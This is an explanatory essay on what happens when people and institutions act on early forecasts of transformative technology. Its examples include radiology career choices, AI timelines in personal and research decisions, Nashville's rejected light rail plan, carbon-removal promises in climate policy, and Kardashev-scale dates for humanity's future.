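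Surveys elsewhere have produced very different numbers. About half of the 484 British students in *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology* said AI made them less likely to consider radiology. The share was 29% in *Attitudes and perceptions of Thai medical students regarding artificial intelligence in radiology*. Of the 281 students surveyed for *Impact of the Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, 9.6% said they would change their choice of specialty because of AI, and another 34% said they might.

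The wording of the survey questions probably explains a lot of this variation. Someone who always wanted to be a surgeon can truthfully say AI has made them less likely to consider radiology if their chance of choosing it fell from 2% to 1%. The Canadian and American surveys are more useful because they asked about students who would otherwise have put radiology first.

Some medical students still worry about AI's effect on radiology. In a newer survey of 401 Canadian students and residents (doctors in specialist training), summarised by the imaging company RT Medical, AI discouraged 33% of those drawn to radiology and encouraged 13%. Respondents who thought AI would reduce demand for radiologists were half as likely to be interested in the specialty. RT Medical concludes that this belief is enough to change people's careers, but a lack of interest could also lead to the belief. Gong and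 colleagues found that students with significant experience of radiology were less anxious about AI, so people who were never interested may expect demand to fall because they know less about the job.

The numbers who trained in radiology do not clearly reflect what students told these researchers. The table combines American training posts in diagnostic radiology and in interventional radiology, where doctors use scans to guide procedures. It covers posts that students enter in their first or second year after medical school, and the figures come from AuntMinnie (2026), a radiology news site.

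| Year | Posts offered | Posts filled | Share filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,297 | 1,296 | 99.9% |
| 2023 | 1,325 | 1,323 | 99.8% |
| 2024 | 1,350 | 1,343 | 99.5% |
| 2025 | 1,410 | 1,388 | 98.4% |
| 2026 | 1,477 | 1,442 | 97.6% |

Hospitals filled 146 more posts in 2026 than in 2022. The share filled fell slightly because they were offering 180 more.

These figures don't prove that the students who said they were discouraged were exaggerating. In 2026, 1,741 people applied for the 1,083 diagnostic posts that start in the second year. If AI had deterred another sixth of them, about 1,450 would have remained, still far more than the number of posts. AI could therefore discourage many good candidates without leaving any posts empty.

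The number of applicants is a better measure of any effect, but it doesn't follow Hinton's forecast very closely either. Radiology Business reports that applications for the main group of diagnostic posts reached a record 2,014 in 2023, seven years after he told people to stop training radiologists. The pool of applicants for diagnostic radiology has since shrunk by 15.5%, according to the programme directors' association, APDR. Newer AI systems may have discouraged some students, but a fall from a record year could have many other causes.

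### Losing a job or expecting a different world

Most of the Canadian students in 2018 were worried about a much smaller change than a transformative one. About 68% agreed that AI would reduce the demand for radiologists, but only 29% thought it would replace them in the foreseeable future. *Factors associated with choosing diagnostic radiology as a future specialty*, a survey of Palestinian medical students, found a narrower gap, with 40% expecting AI to reduce the number of radiologists needed and 32% expecting it to replace them within the students' own lifetimes.

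Switching from radiology to psychiatry makes sense for someone who expects AI to take over reading scans but leave most other medical work alone. Someone who expects AI to do nearly all work within ten years has little reason to prefer psychiatry, and may wonder whether to spend ten years training for anything. The radiology surveys are good evidence that a technology forecast can affect careers, but they provide little evidence about people who expect the whole economy to change. They also cover only choices within medicine, so they can't show how many students leave university because of AI.

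People who expect a much larger change have described their decisions online. Many of the replies in *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, a discussion from around 2022, came from people who thought they might have only ten or twenty years left. (A timeline here is a person's estimate of when the change will come.) One young doctor in India was avoiding radiology and surgery because machines might take over those specialties. The doctor also expected to be dead by their forties, more likely than not, and was avoiding any specialist training that would last more than ten years. They still planned to marry and have children, because they thought even a short childhood would be worth living.

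Another participant was reconsidering plans to have children, and preferred to spend the time and money on children already in their life. A father whose two young daughters wanted to be an artist and a teacher wondered whether either career would make sense in twenty years. He thought about it a lot, but mostly did nothing and encouraged them to do whatever they liked. A grandparent recommended the trades, thinking that robots were unlikely to replace plumbers soon.

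The effect on people's mood varied just as much. In a separate discussion, someone whose estimate had moved about twenty years closer in a few months compared the experience to receiving a terminal diagnosis. They sought counselling, found that antidepressants helped, and began throwing more parties for loved ones. But a participant in the first discussion said that short timelines had greatly improved their mental health, because they preferred a dramatic end to a slow decline. Someone else had finally asked out their crushes, and it went well.

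These accounts show that some people make private decisions with an early date in mind, and that the same date can lead to opposite decisions. They can't show how common this is, because the participants already cared about AI risk and the question invited people who had changed something to explain what. It is also unclear how many followed through. One reclusive participant wanted to leave their parents' house before the world changed, but admitted to having done nothing about it. They later reported having spent some time on a friend's farm, but only after a reminder from another reader.

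### Acting now or building skills first

Students who want to influence how AI turns out also have to decide whether to start work now or spend several years learning to do it better. Toby Ord considers this choice in *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026 by Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. He argues that nobody should plan around a single date. He thinks there is an 80% chance that transformative AI will arrive between 3 and 100 years from now.

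Forecasters known for predicting early dates also give wide ranges. Ord breaks down, by American presidential term, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will be able to match the best human experts in nearly all intellectual work. The forecast gives a 28% chance of such AI arriving in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Someone who prepared only for the next term, because it was the most likely, would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

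Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. He once thought he had no time to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have a real effect. But if the book would be useless once transformative AI arrived and fully useful otherwise, the risk reduces its expected value by only about 20%. The risk is greater for longer plans, such as ten years of medical training. Ord's median date is 2038, so someone who starts that training now has only slightly better than even odds of finishing before transformative AI arrives, although the training might still be useful afterwards.

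Some slow projects can grow enough to make up for the risk that transformative change arrives before they produce results. In 2009, Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain the best about half the time once they take AI into account. He thinks people who work on AI risk, unlike governments, may be relying too heavily on change coming early.

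His critics give two main reasons to prepare for an early change even if a late one is more likely. Fewer people are working on the problem now, so each can make more difference, and a sudden change may be more dangerous. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) examines this argument by comparing three dates, 2027, 2035 and 2045, by which AI might do all AI research. Leverage means how much good someone can expect to do if a given date is right, regardless of how likely it is.

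According to the note, preventing AI from taking over is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. Two researchers each estimated how well it would go by multiplying their guesses at the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, putting people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding later mistakes. For 2027, the first researcher guessed 76%, 97%, 57% and 50%, which multiply to 0.21. Their estimate for 2035 was 0.27. The second researcher's estimates were much lower, at 0.044 for 2027 and 0.068 for 2035.

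By these estimates, a future in which AI research is automated in 2035 would be worth 29% or 54% more than one in which that happens in 2027. If the two dates are equally likely, concentrating on 2027 makes sense only for people who could reduce the risk of a takeover by at least that much more if automation came in 2027. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet this condition. It favours dates closer to 2035 for people giving money, and dates more like 2045 for work on improving the future in other ways.

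The researchers call their numbers rough and say they might have ranked the options differently on another day. The two researchers also disagree about the value of the future by a factor of four or five, so the 29% and 54% are best read as illustrations. Still, the note gives students a reason not to copy established researchers. A first-year student could do very little before the end of 2027, so the urgency of that scenario is a weak reason to leave university.

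### What an early date does to the choice

A hypothetical graduate's choice illustrates how much the date matters. The graduate can start a job now or study for five years first. Each year of work produces one unit of value without the extra study and 1.6 units with it. The change comes in either 5 or 20 years, and work after that has no value. The graduate could also work for five years and then study if the change hasn't come.

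| Choice | Value if the change comes in 5 years | Value if it comes in 20 years | Average with a 20% chance of 5 years | Average with a 50% chance of 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work now and never study | 5 | 20 | 17.0 | 12.5 |
| Work for five years, then study | 5 | 21 | 17.8 | 13.0 |
| Study first, then work | 0 | 24 | 19.2 | 12.0 |

Studying first is the best choice if the probability is 20%, Ord's estimate for the next five years, but the worst if it is 50%. One reply to Ord's essay put the chance that AI will do all AI research within five years at 50%, so people who follow the subject closely can disagree enough to reverse the answer.

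Suppose the right probability is 20% but the graduate believes it is 50%. They will go straight to work and lose 1.4 units on average compared with studying first, or 2.2 if they can't return to study later. If they believe 20% when 50% is right, they lose 1.0. In this example, the graduate loses somewhat more by expecting change too soon than by expecting it too late, and much more if they can't go back to study.

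The result also depends on the value of early work. If the probability of an early change is 20%, a year of work before it would have to be worth 2.4 times its value in the table for working first to match studying first. The leverage argument depends on a multiplier of this size, which is plausible for some people. The same reply to Ord argued that work aimed at an early change usually remains useful if the change comes late. If people can learn as well on the job as at university, they have little reason to delay work, whenever the change comes.

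### Choices that people can't undo

In the example, a graduate who got the date wrong can recover by returning to study. Real choices vary a lot in how easily they can be reversed. A student who takes a year off can usually come back, and a programmer who moves into AI safety can probably return to ordinary software. A psychiatrist who regrets avoiding radiology can retrain, but would have to repeat several years of specialist training in their thirties or forties.

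One participant in the online discussion had to decide whether to wear an uncomfortable mouth guard at night to protect their teeth from wear. Expecting transformative change soon inclined them not to wear it. If the change comes soon, they will have slept better, but otherwise they will have damaged teeth for decades, since enamel doesn't grow back.

Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have been very hard to undo if the whole country had followed it. American programmes offered about 5,700 posts in diagnostic radiology from 2018 to 2022, according to APDR's figures. If they had closed for those five years and reopened in 2023, the first new radiologists would have qualified around 2028, and the loss of those 5,700 posts would have added to today's shortage. Programmes that kept training people could still have cut back later if the software had been as good as Hinton expected.

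Some decisions make sense almost regardless of when transformative change arrives. People who see more of their parents lose little if the change is fifty years away, and their time with their parents is limited either way. The same is true of asking out one's crushes, as one participant did. People who expect the change soon can do these things without being certain of it, but they need much stronger evidence before they give up something they can't get back.

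Deciding whether to have children is the hardest case, because waiting can also be irreversible. A couple aged 25 can wait five years to see how AI develops and probably still have a family, but a couple aged 37 would then be 42, when having a child may no longer be possible. By Ord's estimate, there is an 80% chance that transformative AI won't have arrived by then, and the couple may be no surer about the date than they are now. If they waited because a bias toward early dates made them expect it within five years, they could miss having a child they wanted, even though the world had changed little.

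## Public attention and public investment

When a government or a city's voters expect a technology too soon, their mistake can harm everyone who lives there, whereas a couple who put off having children for the same reason mostly harm themselves. An expected change could distort public decisions by drawing attention away from present problems, or by making a slow investment look pointless because something better seems to be coming soon. These effects can occur separately. For example, a city council can care a great deal about traffic and still refuse to build a railway because it expects driverless cars.

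### Stories of catastrophe and present harms

In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a response to the editorial, notes that the danger of human extinction from AI had by then come up in the White House and 10 Downing Street. Critics fear that such talk draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

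Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

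The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
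| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occurred | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occurred | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

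The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. It needs adjusting because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if all were false.

Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the critics, and it just misses the threshold. The third experiment was larger, repeated the same question and found a slight rise. Its figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so the headlines probably didn't cause a large drop in concern, though they could have caused a small one.

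A single survey can't show what happens after years of such stories. Concern about present harms might fall too slowly for one survey to detect, or the effects of five headlines might disappear within a week. People could also rate every harm as worrying, whereas a parliamentary committee that spends a morning on extinction can't spend the same morning on biased hiring software. The experiments compared kinds of harm, not dates, so they didn't test whether people who expect a transformed world in five years lose interest in problems that take twenty years to fix.

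Governments and funding bodies could therefore shift their attention even if the public's concerns stay the same. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. It concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not settle questions about funding and regulation.

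Evidence about institutions is hard to interpret, because talk of catastrophe and other changes in AI policy may have a common cause. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that such talk increased investment in AI, and suggests the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted investors and the resulting rush frightened people. A better test would follow regulators' budgets and staff over several years, to see whether those who took up catastrophic risk spent less on present harms than similar regulators who didn't.

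### Driverless cars and Nashville's railway

On 1 May 2018, voters in Nashville, Tennessee, voted on a plan to build five light rail lines and four rapid bus lines by 2032. Apolitical's *Why hype over driverless cars could threaten the future of public transport* puts the cost at $8.95 billion, including maintenance and operations. The campaign group No Tax 4 Tracks argued that new technology, including self-driving cars, would make the system obsolete in the 15 to 20 years it would take to build.

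Others across the country were making the same argument. *Pave Over the Subway* (Badger, 2018) quotes the venture capitalist Frank Chen, who begged cities not to build light rail until they understood the economics of self-driving cars. Randal O'Toole of the libertarian Cato Institute expected most transit agencies to be "zombie agencies" by 2030, collecting taxes mainly to pay off their debts. The forecast gave him another argument against public transport, which he admitted he had considered wasteful long before people got excited about driverless cars.

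The argument is reasonable if the date is right. Suppose a transit system costs $9 billion, opens in eight years and then provides benefits worth $600 million a year until driverless cars make it useless. Ignoring interest, it has to run for 15 years to repay its cost.

| Driverless cars make it useless in | Years of use | Benefits minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2 | −$7.8 billion |
| 20 years | 12 | −$1.8 billion |
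| 30 years | 22 | +$4.2 billion |
| 40 years | 32 | +$10.2 billion |

A city that expects the technological change in 20 years will refuse to build. If the change actually takes 40 years, the city gives up $10.2 billion. A city that builds because it expects 40 years loses $1.8 billion if the change comes in 20. The first city would lose less if it could start building as soon as it noticed its error, but the new system would still take eight years to open.

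Transit planners reply that driverless cars take up too much room to replace trains. According to Badger, a highway lane carries about 2,000 cars an hour, which automation might raise to 8,000, while the best rail systems carry over 50,000 people in the same width. Even at 8,000 an hour, the cars would need to carry more than six people each to match that. This is a strong argument for keeping the New York subway but a weaker one for Nashville, where planners expected at most 71,000 light rail passengers a day by 2040, or about 14,000 per line. If a tenth of them travelled in the busiest hour, each line would carry 1,400 people in that hour, within the range of 600 to 1,600 that Apolitical gives for private cars. Nashville's difficulty, however, was that other traffic already filled the roads.

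Voters rejected the plan by 64% to 36%. Critics had cited driverless cars during the campaign (Planetizen, 2018), but this argument was probably not the main reason for the defeat. In the months before the vote, more than 70% of residents had told pollsters they supported higher taxes for transit. In *Derailed*, Accuardi (2019) mainly blames the supporters' haste, their inconsistent strategy and their failure to consult people outside a small circle. The mayor, who was the public face of the campaign, also resigned two months before the vote. Accuardi wrote for TransitCenter, a foundation that promotes public transport and had paid for a poll used by the plan's supporters, so he had some reason to blame the campaign rather than the plan itself.

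The argument about driverless cars had appeared before, but it hasn't turned voters against public transport in general. According to Streetsblog's *Tampa Republican Vote Down Transit Because Driverless Cars Are Coming*, a Republican politician from the Tampa area used it in 2014 against a plan to expand bus services in Pinellas County, Florida. Voters rejected the plan. But Trains' *With light-rail measure defeated, Phoenix looks forward* reports that 29 of 34 American transit measures passed in 2018, the year Nashville's failed. In 2019, Phoenix voters chose to keep expanding their light rail, and Waymo now also runs driverless taxis there.

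Nashville's first light rail line would have opened in 2026 if everything had gone to plan. According to Blasting News' *Waymo lancia i robotaxi a Nashville in partnership con Lyft*, Waymo started offering rides to the public there on 7 April 2026 with dozens of vehicles. At first the service covered 60 square miles and avoided interstate highways (Pointer and Hauser, *Waymo officially launches its first self-driving car rides across Nashville*). By late October the area had grown to about 80 square miles (Williams, 2026, *Waymo service expands to Green Hills, among other areas*).

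Driverless taxis reached Nashville at about the same time as the trains would have, but they haven't made public transport obsolete. Waymo provides 500,000 trips a week across all its cities, according to a company spokesperson quoted by Pointer and Hauser. That is about 71,000 a day, roughly twice the weekday ridership of Nashville's buses. The 15 to 20 years in the opponents' forecast end between 2033 and 2038, so the forecast is still unresolved.

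In November 2024, Nashville's voters approved a smaller, $3.1 billion plan for better bus services, sidewalks and traffic signals, with no light rail. A state court has since restricted how the city can use the money, according to Planning Magazine's *Billions at Stake as Lawsuits Challenge Voter-Approved Transit Projects*. The city avoided spending billions on rail lines that could have lost passengers to driverless taxis. But residents went without the rapid bus lines due in 2023, and a bus lane would have been useful whether or not buses became driverless.

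### Climate targets and promised technologies

In climate policy, the expectation of a future technology can be hidden inside a computer model. *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* (McLaren and Markusson, 2020) describes five phases of international climate policy, each with a new way of expressing the target and its own promised technologies.

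| Summit that marks the phase | Form of the target | Promised technologies | What had happened by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Stable levels of greenhouse gases | Nuclear power, efficiency, forests | Britain had completed one more nuclear plant |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Percentage cuts in emissions | Efficiency, cleaner fuels, carbon capture at power stations | Gains in efficiency fell far short of the promise |
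| Copenhagen, 2009 | Limits on carbon dioxide in the air | Carbon capture, at fossil fuel plants and with bioenergy | Hardly any carbon capture was in use |
| Durban and Doha, 2011–12 | A total budget for emissions | Removing carbon dioxide from the air | Most methods were still unproven |
| Paris, 2015 | A limit on warming | More kinds of carbon removal | Most methods were still unproven |

Carbon capture means trapping carbon dioxide where people burn fuel and storing it underground. If the fuel is wood or crops, which absorb carbon dioxide as they grow, the process could in theory reduce the amount in the air. Under early proposals, carbon capture would cut emissions from fossil fuel plants by up to 90%, and builders could call a new coal plant "ready" for equipment that nobody had installed. McLaren and Markusson say this helped fossil fuel plant construction continue.

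The models favour distant solutions because they calculate the cheapest way to meet a target and give less weight to later costs. Suppose it costs $100 to avoid emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide today and $300 to remove a tonne in 40 years. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the later cost counts as only about $43 today, so waiting is cheaper in the model. That may be sensible if the removal technology works, but if it doesn't, the carbon dioxide has already been emitted and stays in the air.

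McLaren and Markusson argue that each promised technology started as a cheaper option and became a necessity as governments delayed. By the time of the Paris agreement, modellers could hardly meet the targets without assuming that carbon dioxide would be removed later. This could happen without anyone being dishonest. A scientist could propose a technology, a modeller could include it because it was easy to represent, and a minister could then conclude that unpopular measures were less urgent.

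It is harder to show that governments would have cut emissions faster without these promises. McLaren and Markusson's paper is a historical interpretation. Its national examples are mostly British, and it doesn't compare them with countries that ignored the promises. Cutting emissions was expensive and unpopular, so ministers could have found other reasons to delay. The paper also concentrates on technologies that disappointed, while the costs of some other energy technologies fell faster than experts expected.

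Businesses may rely on future technology in the same way. In *The blind spot that Silicon Valley hype-artists love to exploit*, Agar and Whatley note that big companies have based targets for carbon neutrality on very optimistic forecasts about carbon removal, an optimism they connect with horizon bias. The danger is moral hazard, which means taking more risk because you expect protection from the consequences. For example, a company that emits a million tonnes a year and expects to remove half of it from 2040 has little reason to redesign the factories responsible for that half. If removal arrives ten years late, an extra five million tonnes will have gone into the air.

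But refusing to develop carbon removal could also be a mistake, since the world may need it even if governments cut emissions quickly. *Green Moral Hazards* (Wagner and Zizzamia, 2021) argues that it is often unproductive to reject climate technologies on moral hazard grounds, especially those that would reflect sunlight away from the Earth. *Life in the hole* objects that the term "moral hazard" directs attention too narrowly to individuals. A government could set separate targets for cutting emissions and for removing carbon dioxide, so that hoped-for success in one could not excuse failure in the other.

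### Expecting a short future

People may also see little reason for a slow investment if they think the world will end before it pays off. Barker and Bearce (2013) looked for this effect in *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance*. They found that Americans who believed in Christian end-times theology were less likely than others to support policies against global warming. According to Religion Dispatches' *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy*, belief in the Second Coming of Jesus reduced the probability of strongly agreeing that the government should act by "more than 12 percent". (If that means percentage points, a 40% chance would fall to 28%. If it means 12% of the original chance, it would fall only to about 35%.)

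Barker and Bearce's explanation concerns how long people expect society to last, not just how long they expect to live. A 70-year-old may support a policy that will bring benefits in 50 years for the sake of her grandchildren, but not if she thinks nobody will be here by then. As a check, Barker and Bearce also analysed attitudes to other policies. If a short expected future is the reason, believers should be less keen on other policies with distant benefits, but no less keen on those that bring benefits next year.

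The belief overlaps heavily with politics, so its own effect is hard to isolate. Dolan (2013) quotes Barker and Bearce's figure that 76% of the Republicans in their sample said they held it in 2006. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but can't remove it, because people who hold the belief may differ from others in ways the survey didn't measure. Some may oppose climate policy because they distrust the government or think God controls the weather.

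Someone can also be sure that Jesus will return but think it may take another thousand years, unlike the doomsday group that expected the world to end on a particular day in 2011. A better test would ask people when they expect the end and compare believers who say 20 years with those who say 500. Researchers could ask the same question about AI, separating people who expect extinction from those who expect great abundance, since both groups might see little point in a sea wall that takes 30 years to build.

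### Preparing too soon or too late

People who expect a change too early may prepare for it while others do nothing, and their preparation can be useful even if the date is wrong. The new internet addressing system mentioned earlier is a modest example. Engineers defined it 15 years before the central supply of old addresses ran out in 2011. Most people did not need it for many years, but it gave networks an alternative when they could no longer get enough old addresses.

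Being early did little harm in that case because everyone could keep using the old system in the meantime. Suppose a government can keep a team of experts ready for a new technology for $10 million a year. Building the team takes five years, and being unprepared costs $200 million a year once the technology arrives. Ignoring interest, a government that has its team ready 20 years too early wastes $200 million, while one that starts building its team only when the technology arrives loses $1 billion. Keeping the team ready for 20 years would be worth the cost even if the technology had only a one in five chance of arriving in that time.

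This reasoning doesn't justify giving up something people still need. In the UnHerd article *Will big AI save the world*, Whatley and Agar (2025) describe people who trust AI to solve problems that human minds can't, such as ageing. They also claim that DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, was relying on AI to replace tens of thousands of federal employees and contractors. If the software can't do their work, the government has to hire and train new people, and the public goes without the service in the meantime.

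A government can instead prepare for a new technology while continuing to invest in the old one. In 2018 Las Vegas was planning its first light rail line while running several trials of driverless vehicles. Badger reports that Tina Quigley, who ran the regional transport agency, didn't expect the grander visions of driverless travel to come true within five years, and thought some would take more than ten. The trials let the city learn about the vehicles without making its transport system depend on when they would arrive.

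## When humanity might reach its long-term potential

Governments rarely plan public investments more than a few decades ahead, but some philosophers and physicists have tried to estimate when humanity might achieve most of what it ever could. Nobody will be able to check these estimates for a very long time. Some of them start from a forecast of when a transformative change will begin, so if that forecast is too early, the estimate will probably be too early as well.

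### What would count as getting there

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord uses "long-term potential" to mean the full range of futures still open to humanity, above all the best of them. Interviewed for Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice*, Ord said he was really optimistic about the future if humanity survives the risks it faces. But he puts the chance of losing that future this century at one in six, according to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*.

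*Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord's remark that if people create new kinds of moral agents, the term "humanity" should cover them too. So if AI systems capable of moral reasoning settled other stars, that could count towards humanity's potential.

It is hard to say when humanity would have reached its potential, because the best possible future may be extremely unlikely. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves discusses the related question of whether to define such a catastrophe by the potential it destroys or by the expected value it destroys (the value of each possible future, weighted by its probability). If an accident rules out the best future, and that future had only a one-in-a-million chance, humanity loses a lot of potential but perhaps very little expected value. Estimating when humanity will reach its potential therefore requires deciding how close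 to the best future it must come.

Nick Bostrom's term "technological maturity" is narrower than long-term potential. It means having the capabilities to bring economic output and control over nature close to the highest achievable levels. A dictatorship could be technologically mature and still waste most of humanity's potential.

Humanity would reach its long-term potential later than the start of a transformative change. The Industrial Revolution was transformative, but engineers at the time couldn't make a transistor. If AI took over most office work in 2045, that would be transformative too, but people might still be dying of cancer and be unable to reach another star.

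Ord also thinks humanity should first bring the risk of catastrophe down to a low level, and then spend a long time working out what the best future would be before doing anything irreversible. He calls this second stage the long reflection and guesses that it would be worth spending centuries or more on it, while ordinary life and most kinds of progress carried on. Ord is recommending this, not predicting it, but if people followed his advice, humanity would fulfil its potential only hundreds of years after the technology was ready.

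Settling the galaxy would take much longer. Karnofsky's 10% chance within 100 centuries was only for launching a galaxy-wide civilisation. The far side of the Milky Way is roughly 75,000 light-years away, so ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need about 750,000 years to get there.

### Dates based on energy use

Many of the published dates come from the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. It ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. A Type I civilisation can use the energy available on its planet, a Type II civilisation the energy of its star, and a Type III civilisation the energy of its galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan turned this into a continuous scale,

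*K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6) / 10

where *P* is power in watts. Type I is then 10¹⁶ watts and Type II is 10²⁶. In 2018 the world used about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, which gives a *K* of 0.728. That sounds like almost three-quarters of the way to Type I, but each 0.1 on the scale is a tenfold increase, so humanity would need about 530 times as much energy as it used in 2018.

The date depends almost entirely on how fast energy use is assumed to grow.

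| Yearly growth from 2018 | Year humanity reaches 10¹⁶ watts |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2648 |
| 2% | 2334 |
| 3% | 2230 |
| 7% | 2111 |

In *Avoiding the Great Filter*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2022) report that the physicist Michio Kaku assumed energy use would grow by 3% a year and expected humanity to reach Type I on the Kardashev scale in 100 to 200 years. They also cite a more recent estimate of 2347, which they consider too simple and somewhat optimistic because it ignores practical limits on growth. Their own model treats each energy source separately. In it, fossil fuel use peaks in 2030 and falls to about 1% of that peak by 2050, to meet climate targets. Renewable energy grows by 2.17% a year, its average since 1971. Nuclear power grows by 3.24% a year, so that by 2050 it supplies half as much energy as renewables.

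Jiang and colleagues' model predicts that humanity will reach Type I on the Kardashev scale in 2371, only 24 years later than the estimate they criticised. Reaching it by then would require energy use to grow by an average of about 1.8% a year for more than three centuries. Centauri Dreams' *Toward Kardashev Type I* (2022) reports that they consider this date optimistic but achievable.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *2060*, are much less hopeful. They object to an earlier study that put Type I in the mid-24th century by extending *K* in a straight line, which assumes that energy use grows exponentially. They find that the growth of *K* has been slowing. Their model, trained on economic, population and climate data from 66 countries, predicts that the world will use 928 to 940 exajoules a year in 2060, over 50% more than today, which gives a *K* of only 0.7474. Even if fusion power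 arrives around 2060 and speeds up growth as much as the last industrial revolution did, *K* reaches just 0.77 by the end of the century.

Zhang and colleagues say that Type I may be millennia away on the present course. If energy use kept rising by the same amount each year as in their forecast to 2060, reaching Type I would take about 37,000 years. If it grew by 2.43% a year, the average they give for 1965 to 2020, reaching Type I would take about 260 years. A few decades of data can't show which kind of growth will last for centuries, so neither number is much use as a forecast.

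A newer study, *From Earthbound to Stars* (Jiang and Das, 2025), shows how unstable these calculations are. It presents four simulations with different growth rates for nuclear power and different definitions of Type I.

| Power needed for Type I | Yearly growth of nuclear power | Date of Type I |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ watts | 1.04% | 2944 |
| 10¹⁶ watts | 1.57% | 2636 |
| 2.03 × 10¹⁷ watts | 1.04% | 3235 |
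| 2.03 × 10¹⁷ watts | 1.57% | 2271 |

Jiang and Das chose 2271 as their headline date, when they project that energy use will reach 2 × 10¹⁷ watts. But with nuclear growth of 1.57%, they also project that it will reach 10¹⁶ watts in 2636. These dates contradict each other, because growing energy use has to pass the lower level first. They explain the early date by a higher average growth rate, but the table gives both runs the same rate. Their date for Type II, between 3200 and 3500, depends on optimistic assumptions and on inventions such as a swarm of solar collectors around the sun.

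*Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) cites a prediction from the 1970s that humanity would need to build that swarm by 2400 if energy use grew by 7% a year. At the 2.43% growth rate that Zhang and colleagues report, humanity wouldn't use 10²⁶ watts until about 3240. The prediction was conditional, so it wasn't exactly wrong, but anyone who expected 7% growth to continue would have expected the swarm more than 800 years too early.

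A more basic problem is that energy use is a poor measure of what a civilisation can do. Replacing an old light bulb with an LED gives the same light for much less electricity, but it slightly lowers *K*. Humanity could reach technological maturity well below 10¹⁶ watts, or pass that level while wasting most of the energy.

### A century of progress in a decade

Extrapolating from past energy use also assumes that the pace of invention won't change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI systems will probably match the combined research effort of humans within two decades, and that a century of technological progress could then take less than ten years. According to Forethought's summary, the acceleration "may well begin before the decade is out".

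They estimate how much extra research this would take with a standard economic model in which extra effort has diminishing returns. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling the effort speeds up progress by only about 68%. To make progress ten times faster, effort has to rise about 21.5-fold. Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out, so effort then has to keep growing by 40% a year, compared with 4% in the past. Over ten years, that growth multiplies effort by another 29, bringing it to about 620 times its starting level (21.5 × 29).

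A 600-fold increase in ten years means nearly doubling every year. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's cautious scenario, once AI research effort matches human effort, it grows fivefold every year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. By their model, that would produce more than 300 years' worth of progress.

One objection is that research needs more than thinking. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, no matter how many AI systems work on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance fast enough to raise the average rate of progress, and that enormous amounts of thought could go into designing better experiments. But they also consider a model in which extra researchers soon run out of useful work to do in parallel. In that model, the ten-million-fold increase makes technology grow only about 13 times faster, before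 accounting for discoveries getting harder. They acknowledge that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear under that assumption.

Nobody knows how much progress remains before technological maturity. Suppose it would take 1,000 years at the recent pace, and that AI makes progress ten times faster from 2040. Humanity would then reach maturity in 2140. If the acceleration starts 30 years later, in 2070, maturity also comes 30 years later, in 2170. But if maturity would take 10,000 years at the recent pace, it comes in 3040 even if the acceleration starts in 2040. Someone who forecast the arrival of advanced AI correctly but assumed the 1,000-year figure would therefore expect maturity 900 years too early.

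Faster invention might do little to shorten the long reflection, because people and institutions don't speed up along with technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours at ten times its actual speed. AI advisers might help people decide more quickly, but people would still need time to change their minds in a debate about the future of humanity.

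### The chance of living to see it

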